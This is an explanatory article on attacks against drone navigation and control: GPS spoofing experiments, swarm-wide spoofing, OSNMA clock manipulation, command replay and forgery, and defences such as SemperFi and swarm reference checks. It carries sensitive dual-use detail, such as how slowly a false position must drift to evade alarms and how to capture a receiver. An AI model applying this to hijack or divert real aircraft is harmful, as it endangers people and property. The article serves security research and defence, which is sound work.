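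Shepard and colleagues explain that spoofing breaks the autopilot's feedback loop, so the spoofer's operator has to correct the drone's course instead, which requires knowing its true location in real time to within metres. An attacker can push the drone in a chosen direction with a steady false signal, but needs this feedback to bring it to a chosen destination.

The drone's other sensors also limit how abruptly an attacker can steer it. If the drone takes ten seconds to reach its speed of 1 metre per second, it accelerates at 0.1 metres per second squared, about 1% of gravity. The readings would be affected in the same way if the filter's tilt estimate were off by about half a degree, so a slow drift can pass for ordinary sensor error, but a sudden jump of 60 metres can't.

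### The helicopter at White Sands

Iran said it had used GPS spoofing to land the US RQ-170 drone it displayed in December 2011. A University of Texas team doubted this but wanted to know whether the method could work on a civilian drone. The team tried it on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security.

The target was the team's own Hornet Mini, an unmanned helicopter of a type that police use, about five feet long. *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), from WNCG, a research group at the university, gives its price as $80,000. The helicopter combined GPS with an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors, using the same kind of filter as ArduPilot.

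The helicopter hovered on autopilot at about 60 feet (18 metres). The team reported that its spoofer was on a hilltop about 620 metres away, which other accounts round up to half a mile (WNCG) or a kilometre (WIRED's *Drone Hijacking?*, 2012). The team aligned its counterfeit signals with the real ones at the helicopter's antenna and then overpowered them, which captured the receiver instantly. The helicopter moved in the opposite direction when the false signals indicated that it was drifting. It then dropped in response to a false climb, and a safety pilot took over just before it would have hit the ground.

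The helicopter dropped even though it measured height only with its altimeter, not with GPS. Its filter still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height, and that was enough to bring it down. Designers who want to keep false data out of a filter have to check every path by which the data can get in.

Shepard and colleagues claimed only "short-term 3-dimensional control" of the drone. They wrote that making a drone spin out of control and crash isn't difficult with a spoofer, "but fine-grained control certainly is". Fine-grained control would require an attacker to track the drone, model how its autopilot reacts, and estimate its intended path.

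The conditions also favored the attackers. Their target was hovering at a spot they knew, and nobody was trying to stop them. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) describes the target as "an unprotected UAV in ideal conditions" and reports that its mode for flying without GPS was off. This seems inconsistent with the team's statement that the helicopter was in its stock configuration. If the mode was off, the test shows only what happens to a drone with no fallback, which is a weaker result.

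A month later Todd Humphreys, who led the team, told a congressional hearing that an attacker could hijack a drone "from miles away", FlightGlobal reported. The team had not shown that, and still planned to try a moving drone from 10 km, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV*. A strong enough transmitter could certainly reach a receiver miles away, but that does not mean an attacker could steer the vehicle carrying it.

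In the same testimony, Humphreys recommended that the US require spoof-resistant navigation on non-recreational drones heavier than 18 pounds (*Taking It to the House*, 2012). That rule would not have covered the Hornet Mini, the drone that prompted it, which weighs about 10 pounds.

### What it means to capture an estimate

Two years later, the team developed a theory from the experiment. In *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) count a drone as captured once the spoofer can eventually control its position and velocity estimates. A drone captured in this sense is not in the attacker's possession, and the attacker may not be able to steer it anywhere useful. The attacker controls the position estimate, $p + b$, but controlling the true position, $p$, is a separate problem, which the paper treats as "post-capture control".

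The theory distinguishes overt spoofing from covert spoofing, in which the attacker tries to avoid detection. A covert attacker has less freedom, because each false movement must be plausible given the data the drone's filter receives from other sensors. The attacker can still move the drone far from its flight plan without raising an alarm, but doing so may take a long time.

Kerns and colleagues claim only rudimentary control in their field test, which ended in a crash. They achieved finer control in simulation, but Noh and colleagues think the simulated drone was too simple. Its direction of travel kept changing during the attack in ways the attacker could not predict or control. The model also had no failsafe for satellite navigation, whereas real consumer drones change their behaviour when their position fixes look wrong.

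### Leading consumer drones away

Noh and colleagues, most of them at the South Korean university KAIST, studied spoofing as a defense against intruding drones. Jamming may leave a drone hovering over the site it threatens, where it is still dangerous if it carries explosives. The researchers wanted to lead the drone away instead, and with government approval they spoofed real drones outdoors.

The result depended mostly on how each drone model behaved after losing its satellite signals. Two DJI models stopped following their route and hovered. When they locked on to a signal again, even a counterfeit one, they used it to hold their position, so if it falsely showed them drifting steadily east, they flew west to correct for it.

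The Parrot Bebop 2 also hovered, but after about a minute it locked on to the false signal and resumed its route. It then flew in the direction that would have taken it from its false position to the next waypoint. An attacker who knew the waypoint could therefore set the drone's heading by choosing the false position.

The 3DR Solo stopped using satellite fixes until its pilot intervened, so abrupt spoofing could only deny it satellite navigation. An aligned attack might still work, because the Solo's failsafe acted only when the satellite and inertial velocities disagreed for about a second. A stricter check would have caused many false alarms near tall buildings. The researchers tested the aligned attack only in simulation.

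| Drone | Behaviour once it locks on to a signal again | Test | Largest error in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 3 Standard | Holds position by satellite | 10 flights | About 19° |
| DJI Phantom 4 | Holds position by satellite | 10 flights | Under 3° |
| Parrot Bebop 2 | Resumes its route | 10 flights | About 10° |
| 3DR Solo | Ignores satellite fixes until the pilot acts | 15 false starting positions, simulated | Under 9° |

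The false signals failed to steer the Phantom 4 at first because it also received GLONASS, the Russian system, so the team had to jam that too. After that, it flew much straighter than the Phantom 3. The researchers thought that its camera and ultrasonic sensors kept it steadier, so better sensors seem to have made the drone follow the false signals more precisely.

These are the best outdoor results on steering, but they measure the drone's direction, not whether it reached a target. After half a kilometre, a drone that is 3° off course misses its target by about 26 metres, and one that is 19° off misses by about 160 metres. As Noh and colleagues say, the hijacker could correct the heading along the way, but that again requires tracking the drone.

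The flights tested only one direction for each model. A hovering DJI drone would probably respond the same way in any direction, since nothing about hovering favours west over north. The Bebop result is less likely to hold in practice, because the team had set the drone's destination, which a real defender would have to work out. In further simulations, false signals could steer drones using two other common route-following methods in only three directions: along the track, or at right angles to it on either side, so reaching anywhere else would take a zigzag.

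The plan also assumes that the defender has located the drone, identified its model, studied that model in advance and jammed its control link so that the pilot can't intervene. An airport might manage this for popular models but would struggle with a home-built drone.

### Steering with a joystick

Fully controlling a drone's flight takes much more than pushing it steadily in one direction. In *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022) tried to control all of a drone's movements, including its speed, using only false GPS signals and without crashing it. They broadcast the signals at popular DJI and Autel drones in a controlled chamber, using a generator that a person could control with a keyboard or joystick.

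The drones were still vulnerable to spoofing, but taking them over completely required careful changes to the signals in real time. This is expected given the broken feedback loop, and it doesn't conflict with the straight flights that Noh and colleagues recorded. A joystick lets the attacker respond to what the drone does.

A chamber makes that response about as easy as it can be, because the drone is close by, there is no wind and the attacker can see every movement. Outdoors, the attacker would need radar or cameras to track the drone's movements, and any delay in that information would make the drone harder to control. The experiment shows that takeover is possible on commercial drones, but provides little evidence about the range at which anyone could do it.

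### Spoofing a whole area

An attacker with a single transmitter can't avoid tracking the vehicle, because the broadcast false position doesn't change when the receiver moves. A ship with two receivers 50 metres apart can also detect the attack, because both will report the same position.

Real satellites don't have this problem because their signals arrive from different directions. GNSS-WASP, the attack that Tibaldo and colleagues designed, imitates that arrangement. At least four drones carry transmitters high above the target area, each in the direction of the satellite it imitates. When a receiver below moves 10 metres, its distances to the transmitters change in almost the same way as its distances to real satellites would, so its false position also moves about 10 metres.

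In the notation above, the attacker has fixed the offset $b$ instead of the position $p + b$. The autopilot's feedback loop stays intact, so a vehicle should settle at $w - b$ even if no one tracks it. A formation would shift as a whole and keep its shape.

The imitation is imperfect because the transmitters are much closer than satellites. With a transmitter 5 km away, a receiver that moves 500 metres at right angles to the signal gets 25 metres farther from the source. With a satellite 20,000 km away, the same move adds less than a centimetre. The receiver's clock correction absorbs any part of this error that is common to all the transmitters, and the rest distorts the false position.

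The prototype used six transmitters and commercial receivers. For two receivers about 10 metres apart, the distance between their spoofed positions was wrong by an average of 0.97 metres, even 1 km from the centre of the attack. The absolute position error was larger, averaging up to 10.52 metres for a single receiver up to 750 metres from the centre. This error matters less to the attacker, because a victim with no other source of position can't measure it.

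But the researchers sent the signals through cables, because broadcasting them would have been illegal and possibly dangerous, and used software to add the delays that distance would cause. They also did not spoof a moving vehicle, so the smooth diversion of a fleet is still a prediction based on bench tests of receivers.

Even there, the transmitters' clocks were hard to keep synchronised. In one test, the average position error was about 2 metres when the clocks were synchronised and 49 metres when they drifted apart, and the team had difficulty evaluating the system on a warm summer day. In the field, the drones carrying the transmitters would also have to hold their positions precisely in the wind.

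The GNSS-WASP paper suggests that an attacker could gain complete control of a swarm, which seems too strong. The attacker can shift every machine in the area by roughly the same amount, but can't send one left and another right. The attacker also needs to know the swarm's route to choose where it ends up. Without the route, GNSS-WASP is still very good for diverting the swarm.

### One false position in a swarm

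An attacker can also give a false position to just one member of a formation. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, looked for cases in which this makes another member crash.

In the swarms studied, each drone sends its position to the others. Its software then weighs three aims: reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and staying with the group. In one simulated delivery, five drones approached an obstacle, and the fifth was about to pass it on the right. The attacker sent the fourth drone false satellite signals, which made it appear to move away from the fifth. The fifth drone's software turned it to close the gap, and this pull outweighed the push away from the obstacle, so the drone flew into the obstacle.

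The offsets were only 5 or 10 metres. Many defences for single drones ignore errors up to that size because ordinary GPS errors can be as large. A lone drone 10 metres out of place is usually safe, but in a swarm its neighbours respond to the error. A crash investigator would also start with the drone that hit the obstacle, even though its own GPS was working properly.

Yao and colleagues wrote two programs that search simulated missions for such weaknesses. The first succeeded in 48.8% of cases with one well-known swarm algorithm and found no weaknesses in another. The second found weaknesses in both, with average success rates of 60.2% and 86.5%. A single search that finds nothing is therefore not enough to show that a swarm is safe. Success was more likely in larger swarms and with larger offsets.

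These percentages measure how often a program could find a damaging attack in simulation after trying different targets and timings, not an attacker's odds in the field. A real attacker would get one attempt, and would need to know the swarm's path, its algorithm and the obstacle's position. The signal would also have to reach one drone without disturbing the others. Yao and colleagues cite evidence that a carefully weakened signal can leave a drone two metres away unaffected, but delivering such a signal to a drone in flight is harder than showing that it stays local.

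### How much easier is diversion?

To divert a drone, an attacker must get its receiver to accept false signals and its autopilot to keep using them. Cheap equipment can spoof an unprotected civil receiver at short range. Whether the autopilot keeps using the false signals depends on the drone's failsafe, and many consumer drones were designed to recover from a lost signal, not a forged one. The attacker doesn't need to know the drone's route or even see it. A state transmitter that spoofs a whole region, such as the Russian ones Lithuania has been tracking, can divert aircraft its operators have never detected.

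To take over a drone, the attacker also needs a live and accurate track of it, some knowledge of its route or of how its autopilot reacts, and a way to stop the pilot from intervening, all maintained throughout the flight. None of these experiments brought a free-flying drone to a chosen landing spot kilometres away. Researchers controlled a drone for a few moments at White Sands and controlled the heading of consumer drones in the outdoor flights.

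A defender may only need to control a drone's heading. An airport that wants a drone gone doesn't much care which empty field it ends up in. But the exact destination matters to a thief who wants the cargo or an attacker who wants to turn an armed drone on a particular building.

### Civil experiments and military receivers

The drones in these experiments relied on open civil signals. GPS also broadcasts an encrypted signal for military users. The aligned attack that worked at White Sands starts from a perfect copy of the civil code, and an attacker can't make such a copy of the military code because it is secret. Shepard and colleagues thought that this would make the military signal "incredibly difficult to spoof".

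Even when satellite signals are encrypted, an attacker can receive genuine ones and retransmit them with a delay, which changes their timing without breaking the encryption. Tibaldo and colleagues note that such relay attacks have worked against cryptographic protection on civil signals. This is a reason not to call encrypted receivers spoof-proof, but it isn't evidence that anyone has steered a military drone this way.

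The more practical weakness may be a receiver's fallback to civil signals. Some experts suggested that Iran could have jammed the military signals to the drone it captured and then spoofed the civil ones, if the aircraft was programmed to switch between them. Neither the CIA nor the Pentagon had explained the loss when WNCG wrote about it in July 2012, so the suggestion remained a guess. The fallback is still worth checking, because a receiver that switches to open signals when jammed loses the protection of encryption during an attack.

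Military drones may have other protections. According to an industry statement in IEEE Spectrum's *Drones and GPS Spoofing Redux*, armed forces were already using anti-spoofing technology, and some unmanned aircraft had backup inertial systems or could navigate by radio links. The industry had an interest in reassuring people, but inertial backup is a real obstacle because the longer a drone can navigate accurately without satellites, the less it has to rely on a suspicious signal.

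However, a drone on a military mission may not carry a military receiver. *On GPS spoofing of aerial platforms*, a review of the threat, attributes manufacturers' neglect of security to market pressure to reduce size, weight, power and cost. The same pressure applies to weapons that armies build by the thousand and expect to lose. If such a drone navigates by civil signals, the civilian experiments are a fair guide to how easily false signals could divert it, whatever its payload.

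## Can a vehicle tell that its position is false, and find its true one?

A careful, aligned spoofing attack causes no loss of lock and no jump in position, so to detect it, a drone has to look for subtler signs in the signal or compare its satellite position with something the attacker doesn't control. Once it has rejected its satellite position, the drone still needs to know its true position to navigate.

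### Checking the signal

Genuine GPS signals reach the ground at a low and fairly predictable power, so a receiver can raise an alarm when incoming signals seem too strong. This catches an attacker who drowns out the satellites, but it works poorly against an aligned attack. *SemperFi*, by Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues, reports that an aligned attack needs at most 2 or 3 dB more power than the genuine signals, which is no more than double. Signal strength can vary that much in ordinary flight, for instance when the drone tilts.

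A better clue is a second peak from the same satellite. A receiver produces a peak when its copy of a satellite's code lines up with the incoming signal, and during an attack it may produce two, because the genuine signal usually still arrives alongside the false one. To remove the genuine peak, the attacker would have to cancel the real signal exactly at the drone's antenna, which is very difficult if the drone is moving. Burying the real signal under a much stronger one is easier, but would set off the power alarm.

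However, a receiver can't tell from two peaks which signal is genuine, and it struggles to separate peaks that are close together. SemperFi's detector reacts once the peaks are more than 500 nanoseconds apart, which corresponds to a difference of 150 metres in the distance to the satellite. An attacker who only wants to move a drone 50 metres might never reach that threshold.

A spoofer can fake a signal's power more easily than its direction. Satellite signals arrive from all over the sky, whereas signals from a single spoofer all arrive from one place. A receiver with several antennas can measure a signal's direction by comparing when it reaches each antenna. This should catch almost any attack from one transmitter. It could miss GNSS-WASP, which puts each transmitter in the direction of the satellite it imitates, but few attackers could keep a fleet of synchronised transmitters in the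 air.

### Cancelling the attacker's direction

Null steering, the technique that adjustable antenna arrays use to suppress jamming, can also suppress a spoofer's signals. Genuine signals from other directions still reach the receiver, so it is one of the few defences that both counter the attack and restore the true position.

Before the array can cancel an attacker's signal, it has to find the direction the signal comes from. A jammer is easy to find because its signal is much stronger than everything else. A careful spoofer's signals are about as weak as a real satellite's, so the receiver has to pick them out of the noise before it can tell that several "satellites" share one direction. If the spoofer is in the same direction as a real satellite, the array can't cancel it without losing that satellite too.

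Sharifi and colleagues judge that such arrays are too bulky and use too much power for small multirotors. For a ship, a lorry or a large military drone, an array is probably the strongest single defence against both jamming and spoofing.

### Signals that carry proof of origin

Cryptography can make civil navigation signals harder to forge. Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) lets receivers check that navigation messages from Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, are genuine. The service began operating on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed a tachograph (a device that records driving time) with OSNMA. The service is free and covers almost the whole world, and many receivers need only new software to use it, according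 to ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing*.

OSNMA depends on publishing each key late:

1. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data and a short tag, which the system has computed from the data with a secret key.
2. Typically 30 seconds later, the satellite broadcasts the key.
3. The receiver computes the tag for itself and checks that it matches the one it received.

A forger can't produce a valid tag until the key is public, but after that anyone can, so the receiver has to reject data that arrives after the key's release. The keys form a chain in which running a key through a one-way function gives the key before it. A receiver can therefore check each new key against an older one, but nobody can work out the next key from those already released.

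The tag protects only the message, which contains the satellite's orbit and clock data, and not the signals' arrival times, which determine the position. An attacker can therefore copy the genuine message, tag included, onto counterfeit signals with different timing. The receiver then verifies the message but calculates the wrong position. The European GNSS Service Centre acknowledges that OSNMA doesn't prevent spoofing, though it makes forged navigation data easier to identify.

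The rule against late data has a weakness too. A receiver applies it by comparing the time in the signal with its own clock, usually with a tolerance of about 30 seconds. In *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set the receiver's clock back. Old, already public keys then seemed current, so the researchers could use them to forge messages. Two commercial and two software receivers that support OSNMA accepted false positions the team had chosen.

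The attacks in these experiments did not break the cryptography. The receivers failed because they relied on a clock that an outsider could change, for instance through an unprotected internet time service. A drone that sets its clock from a secure source before take-off and ignores later changes would block this attack, but it would still be vulnerable to an attacker who copies current messages within the 30-second tolerance.

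Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service would protect the timing as well. It encrypts the code on another Galileo frequency, so a forger can't generate that code in advance. A receiver downloads encrypted samples of the code beforehand and records short snapshots of the signal during the flight. When OSNMA publishes the matching key, the receiver decrypts the samples and checks that they appear in the snapshots at the expected time. The same team's simulator paper, *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), described the service as still under development in August 2026. Internal tests had started in December 2025, and the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* set a target of encrypting this signal on all but three satellites within 2026.

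An attacker can rebroadcast genuine signals picked up elsewhere, even if their code is encrypted. The victim's receiver then calculates the position of the antenna that picked them up and treats the extra travel time as a clock error. An extra 3 km adds 10 microseconds, which a receiver with a very steady clock might detect as a sudden jump.

Encryption still makes the attack much harder. The attacker has to relay what an antenna actually receives, and would have to separate the satellites' signals and delay each by a different amount to steer a drone smoothly.

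### The military signal

M-code is the newer encrypted GPS signal for the US military and its allies, designed to resist jamming and spoofing. The first satellite to carry it was launched in 2005, but most of the receivers needed to use it have still not been fielded. Breaking Defense's *Light at the end of M-code’s tunnel?* (2026) reported in July that the responsible US Army office had fielded nearly 4,000 receivers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal programmes, has estimated that American forces may need up to a million. Officials expected to finish testing the receivers for ships and aircraft in fiscal 2027.

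In April 2026 the Pentagon cancelled OCX, the new ground control system for GPS, after spending about $6.27 billion. Tests had exposed problems that could have put existing GPS services at risk, according to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026). The older control system can already run a core version of M-code and will get further upgrades. But in *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise*, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, had blamed the delays to OCX for the fact that full M-code was not in operation.

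Most drones won't benefit even when the programme catches up. The Gray Eagle, a large surveillance and strike drone, is the only uncrewed Army aircraft due to get M-code. An Army spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the limits on size, weight and power in small drones "require other solutions". The realistic choices for a cheap drone are therefore civil signals with better checks or navigation without satellites.

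### Comparing the fixes with the drone's own motion

Almost every drone already carries inertial sensors, so comparing them with the satellite fixes costs nothing extra. In one dimension, the filter rejects a fix when

$$\frac{(z - x_{\text{pred}})^2}{P + R} > g^2$$

As before, $z$ is the fix, $x_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction, and $P$ and $R$ are the variances of their errors. The designer chooses $g$, the number of standard deviations to tolerate. If the combined error has a standard deviation of 5 metres and $g$ is 5, the filter rejects any fix more than 25 metres from its prediction. Sathaye and colleagues also give 25 metres as the default radius for ArduPilot's multirotor software.

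The check can fail because the prediction depends on earlier fixes. Suppose an attacker moves the false position by 20 cm per second and the receiver produces five fixes per second, so each fix is 4 cm further out than the last. If the filter corrects itself by a tenth of the difference between fix and prediction each time ($K$ = 0.1), the difference grows to 40 cm, where the correction equals the 4 cm that each new fix adds. This is far below the 25-metre limit. After ten minutes the false position is 120 metres out, but the difference has never exceeded 40 cm because each false fix has moved the prediction towards the next.

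A tighter limit would help only a little, because the attacker could drift the position more slowly. A limit below 40 cm would also reject many genuine fixes, since ordinary satellite errors are often several metres.

Even a crude attack can carry a vehicle far off position before the filter reacts. In a SemperFi test, the attacker gave a hovering drone a constant false position. Small inertial errors made the drone drift, and because its reported position never changed, nothing corrected the drift. The drone travelled 1.16 km in 47 seconds before the filter raised an error.

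An attacker can also corrupt the inertial sensors. Researchers have disturbed gyroscopes with sound and with laser light. In *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, Han and Kim simulated a gyroscope reporting a small rotation that wasn't happening. The flight controller immediately tilted the drone to cancel it. No other sensor measures rotation directly, so the sensor-fusion filter had to infer the fault from the drone's drift and took about 2.5 seconds to begin correcting it. The drone strayed by an average of 404 metres before the error was corrected. A comparable error in the accelerometer moved it only 2.2 metres.

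Han and Kim then trained a program to vary the false rotation, and it steered drones into a chosen area 10 metres in radius in 85% of attempts. They describe this as an upper bound because they assumed that the attacker could already inject precise errors and watch the drone. The satellite fixes in these tests were genuine and eventually exposed the faulty gyroscope. A drone that stops using satellite navigation as soon as it seems unreliable would lose that check.

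### SemperFi

SemperFi is a receiver designed to identify and remove the false signal so that it can use the genuine one. If the position fixes clearly disagree with the inertial sensors, it treats the signal it is following as false. In a careful, aligned attack they agree, and the only clue is the second peak. SemperFi then has to determine which peak is genuine. Always removing the stronger signal would be unsafe, because an attacker who knew this rule could transmit a weak counterfeit and make the receiver delete the real signal.

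The drone makes a series of sudden movements that the attacker can't predict. Genuine position fixes reflect these movements at once, but false ones lag because the attacker has to see the drone move before adjusting the transmission. The lag creates a mismatch with the inertial sensors, and the filter raises an error. Detection took about 6, 12 and 18 seconds in three test scenarios, with the longest time for a drone already flying a route.

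The manoeuvre's success depends on the attacker's reaction time. In simulation, it always exposed an attacker whose signals lagged by 600 milliseconds or more, but at 500 milliseconds it worked in only 35% of 110 flights. Sathaye and colleagues argue that existing ways of tracking drones are too limited in range, precision or speed to keep up. That was a reasonable view when they published in 2022, but attackers' tracking equipment can improve.

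Once SemperFi has identified the false signal, it builds a copy with the same timing, frequency, phase and strength, and subtracts it from everything the antenna receives. It repeats this until the genuine signal is stronger than the false one. This took 2.33 rounds on average, or about half a second on a computer small enough for a drone to carry.

SemperFi reduced a position error of 6.2 km to 2 metres with simulated signals, and one of 4.1 km to 6 metres with recordings of real satellite signals. In a public recording of a closely aligned attack, an error of 72 metres remained because the false and genuine signal peaks nearly coincided. Such peaks are hard to separate, which makes the most careful attacks the hardest to undo. The method also loses the genuine signals if the attacker's are more than 15 dB (about 32 times) stronger. The researchers point out that such a powerful transmitter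 is easy to detect and locate, but locating it doesn't restore the drone's position.

SemperFi has not yet shown that it can rescue a drone in flight. The researchers tested the manoeuvre and the signal recovery separately and had not combined them into a real-time system. The manoeuvre also needs open space, which rules it out for most road vehicles and for drones flying between buildings.

This check would probably also fail against GNSS-WASP, because the false position it creates moves with the drone without the attacker having to react. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, 2026) lists checks that use unpredictable movement among those GNSS-WASP evades.

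### Cameras, maps and terrain

A drone that can't trust any satellite signal needs another source of position. A downward-looking camera can measure how fast the ground is passing, but estimating position from those speeds also adds up their errors, as with inertial sensors. Matching the camera image to a stored map gives the position directly, so errors don't accumulate. A drone can also measure the height of the ground below and match the profile to a terrain map.

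These methods work only where there is something to match. The sea has no landmarks or relief, and darkness, fog or snow can hide the features shown on a map. Radio beacons at known positions avoid that problem, but only within their range. An attacker can also try to fool the camera, but the false view would have to agree with the false satellite position to avoid a mismatch.

### When a whole swarm shifts together

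Drones in a group can check one another's positions. Each one reports its satellite position, and short-range radios measure the real distances between them. If two drones report positions 12 metres apart but the radios measure 5 metres, at least one position is false. This check works well when an attacker spoofs one drone, or when a single ordinary transmitter gives them all the same position.

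Park and Yoo studied a case in which it can't work. Suppose drones $i$ and $j$ report positions $z_i$ and $z_j$, and an attacker shifts every position in the swarm by the same amount, $b$. Then

$$(z_i + b) - (z_j + b) = z_i - z_j$$

If every vehicle in a swarm is shifted by the same amount, the shift cancels out of the distances between them, so those distances remain correct while the swarm drifts away. More accurate radios wouldn't help, because the distances contain no information about where the swarm is.

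The researchers tested this in simulation with a published detector that checks whether the reported positions fit the measured distances. They set it to give a false alarm in 5% of runs without an attack. It flagged one of 60 attacks (1.7%), which is no better than chance. A simpler detector that compares the distances pair by pair also did about as well as chance for drifts of 5 to 20 cm per second.

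A real attack wouldn't shift every drone by exactly the same amount, and for a large swarm it would need several coordinated transmitters. Park and Yoo therefore added errors scaled from the GNSS-WASP prototype. The distance check still missed the attack with errors 100 times larger, and began to detect it when they were about 500 times larger.

Park and Yoo's scaling may favour the attacker, though. They assumed that the prototype's average error of 0.97 metres would shrink to millimetres between drones 5 metres apart, but the prototype's receivers were only about 10 metres apart when they produced that error. An error of nearly a metre between neighbouring drones would be roughly 200 times what Park and Yoo assumed, and would fall between the level the check missed and the level it caught. The check is certain to miss a perfectly uniform shift, but less certain to miss one that an attacker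 could produce today.

### Why an alarm isn't enough

Each drone may still notice the shift with its own sensors. Park and Yoo fed the false positions to the ArduPilot software in simulation, and its built-in check raised no alarm. They then built a separate monitor that smooths the filter's mismatches over time, so that small differences in the same direction stand out. It detected all 20 attacks at each speed from 2 to 20 cm per second. In a further series, it detected all ten attacks at 1 cm per second but only one in ten at 0.5 cm per second.

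The monitor also gave a false alarm in one of ten flights without an attack. Ten flights are too few to establish the rate, but even a low rate matters when attacks are rare. A delivery company with 1,000 flights a day and a 5% false-alarm rate would get about 50 false alarms a day, and probably no real attacks.

An alarm also doesn't give the drone its true position. If the drone has no other source of position, it is in much the same situation as if an attacker had jammed its satellite signals. By default, ArduPilot's multirotor software responds to this kind of filter error by landing on the spot, according to Sathaye and colleagues. An attacker who wants the drone on the ground could therefore set off the alarm on purpose, which takes much less skill than a hidden attack.

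### Finding the swarm's true position

Park and Yoo's solution is to give some of the drones an independent position reference, such as a camera that recognises landmarks. The measured distances determine the shape of the swarm but not its location. The software works out the shape, then moves and rotates it until the drones with references are at the positions those references give. This gives the position of every drone, including those that have only satellite navigation.

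One reference is enough to reveal a shift common to all the vehicles, and two also determine which way the formation points. Recovering every position takes at least three references that don't lie in a straight line. If they did, the software couldn't distinguish the formation from its mirror image.

In the main test, eight simulated drones flew with ArduPilot's filter and controller while a false drift of 20 cm per second pushed them about 10.1 metres off course. Four had references, and over 20 runs the method located the other four with a median error of 39 cm. In a more realistic version, the references came from computer-generated camera images, and the median error was 7.1 cm under 3.2 metres of drift. That version had only five runs, and the researchers kept the drones where the camera could see its landmarks. The camera was accurate to about 6 cm within roughly 4 metres, and its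 error rose sharply beyond that.

These results all come from simulation, with no radio signals or physical drones. In the main test, none of the simulated references gave false positions. When a quarter of them did, the method kept the error to 0.31 metres because it uses the largest group of references that agree. When half gave false positions, the error rose to 2.27 metres because the accurate references were no longer a majority.

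Faults that affect several references at once are a more ordinary danger. Four identical cameras can all fail in the same fog, so a mix of cameras and beacons is safer than more of either. Large swarms also need more references. With only three references, the error for the most distant drones rose from 14.5 metres in a swarm of 16 to 37.2 metres in a swarm of 128.

### How slowly does an attacker have to move?

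A reference can also drift. If a camera's map matching drifts by 1 cm per second, the position it gives will gradually diverge from the satellite position even without an attack, so the alarm has to tolerate some disagreement. An attacker can avoid detection by keeping the false position's error within that tolerance.

Let $\gamma$ be the reference's drift rate and $T$ the length of the flight. Drift alone can create a disagreement of $\gamma T$, so the alarm must ignore anything up to that size. Now suppose an attack starts at time $t_s$ and shifts the satellite position at speed $v$. In the worst case the reference drifts in the same direction, which hides another $\gamma T$ of the shift. The alarm goes off only if

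$$v\,(T - t_s) - \gamma T > \gamma T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v > \frac{2\gamma}{1 - t_s/T}$$

If the attack starts a quarter of the way into the flight, the limit is 2.67$\gamma$. In simulation, Park and Yoo measured

$$v_{\min} \approx 2.66\,\gamma + 1.3 \text{ cm/s}$$

which matches the theory closely, apart from an extra 1.3 cm per second that they attribute to noise in the reference.

With $\gamma$ = 1 cm per second, the smallest detectable drift is 3.96 cm per second. An attacker who keeps the drift just below that for the last 450 seconds of a ten-minute flight moves the swarm almost 18 metres without setting off the alarm, which is enough to put a delivery drone on the wrong side of a road.

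The 18-metre figure is extrapolated from default runs of only 80 seconds. An attack in the last 60 seconds of such a run would move the swarm 2.4 metres. The noise term would probably shrink on longer flights, because the same position noise matters less over a longer attack. The drift term alone gives 12 metres over 450 seconds, so the real figure for this detector is probably between 12 and 18 metres.

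A better detector can track how the disagreement changes as well as its size. Drift tends to be steady, whereas an attack adds a bend when it starts. Park and Yoo's second method looks for this bend, and on average estimated the attack's speed to within 0.2 to 0.5 cm per second. It first needs at least ten seconds of clean data. It also can't separate an attack from drift if both begin together and grow the same way, though an attacker would need some luck or inside knowledge to achieve that.

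The cheapest improvement may be a reference that doesn't drift, such as a fixed beacon. With a beacon, $\gamma$ is close to zero and only the noise term remains, so an attack that stays hidden for a minute can move the swarm by about 80 cm. This suits a warehouse yard or a regular landing site better than a long flight across open country, where there are no beacons.

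## Can an outsider send commands that a drone obeys, and what stops it?

A drone with an accurate position fix will still fly to the wrong place if it accepts an attacker's commands. For the attacker, false commands have a large advantage over false satellite signals because they leave the autopilot's feedback loop working. A spoofer has to keep correcting the drone's course, but an attacker who controls the commands can send a destination and let the autopilot fly there. The drone may even report its progress on the way.

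Getting a drone to accept an outsider's command is harder than sending it. That depends mostly on whether the drone checks who sent the command, and many drones don't unless their owners change a setting.

### Ways into a command channel

Some control links are open to anyone. A Wi-Fi drone works much like a router, creating a network that the pilot's phone joins, as Nassi, Shabtai and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2019). In 2019, almost every drone under $100 with live video worked this way. If the network has no password, a stranger's phone can also join and may be able to steer the drone.

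An attacker can also record a genuine command and transmit it again later. This replay can work even on an encrypted link, because the attacker doesn't need to read a message to repeat it. Someone who recorded the radio traffic just before a drone landed can guess that replaying it will probably make the drone land. To prevent replay, each message needs a counter or timestamp that an outsider can't change, and the drone has to reject old messages.

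Replaying a recorded command only repeats what the operator once ordered, while forging one lets an attacker choose a new destination. To forge a command, the attacker has to know the message format, and also the key if the drone checks for one. Keeping the format secret is weak protection. In 2016 the security researcher Nils Rodday showed that encryption was switched off on the radio link of a type of drone used by police and costing tens of thousands of dollars. Once Rodday had worked out the format, the drone accepted outside commands.

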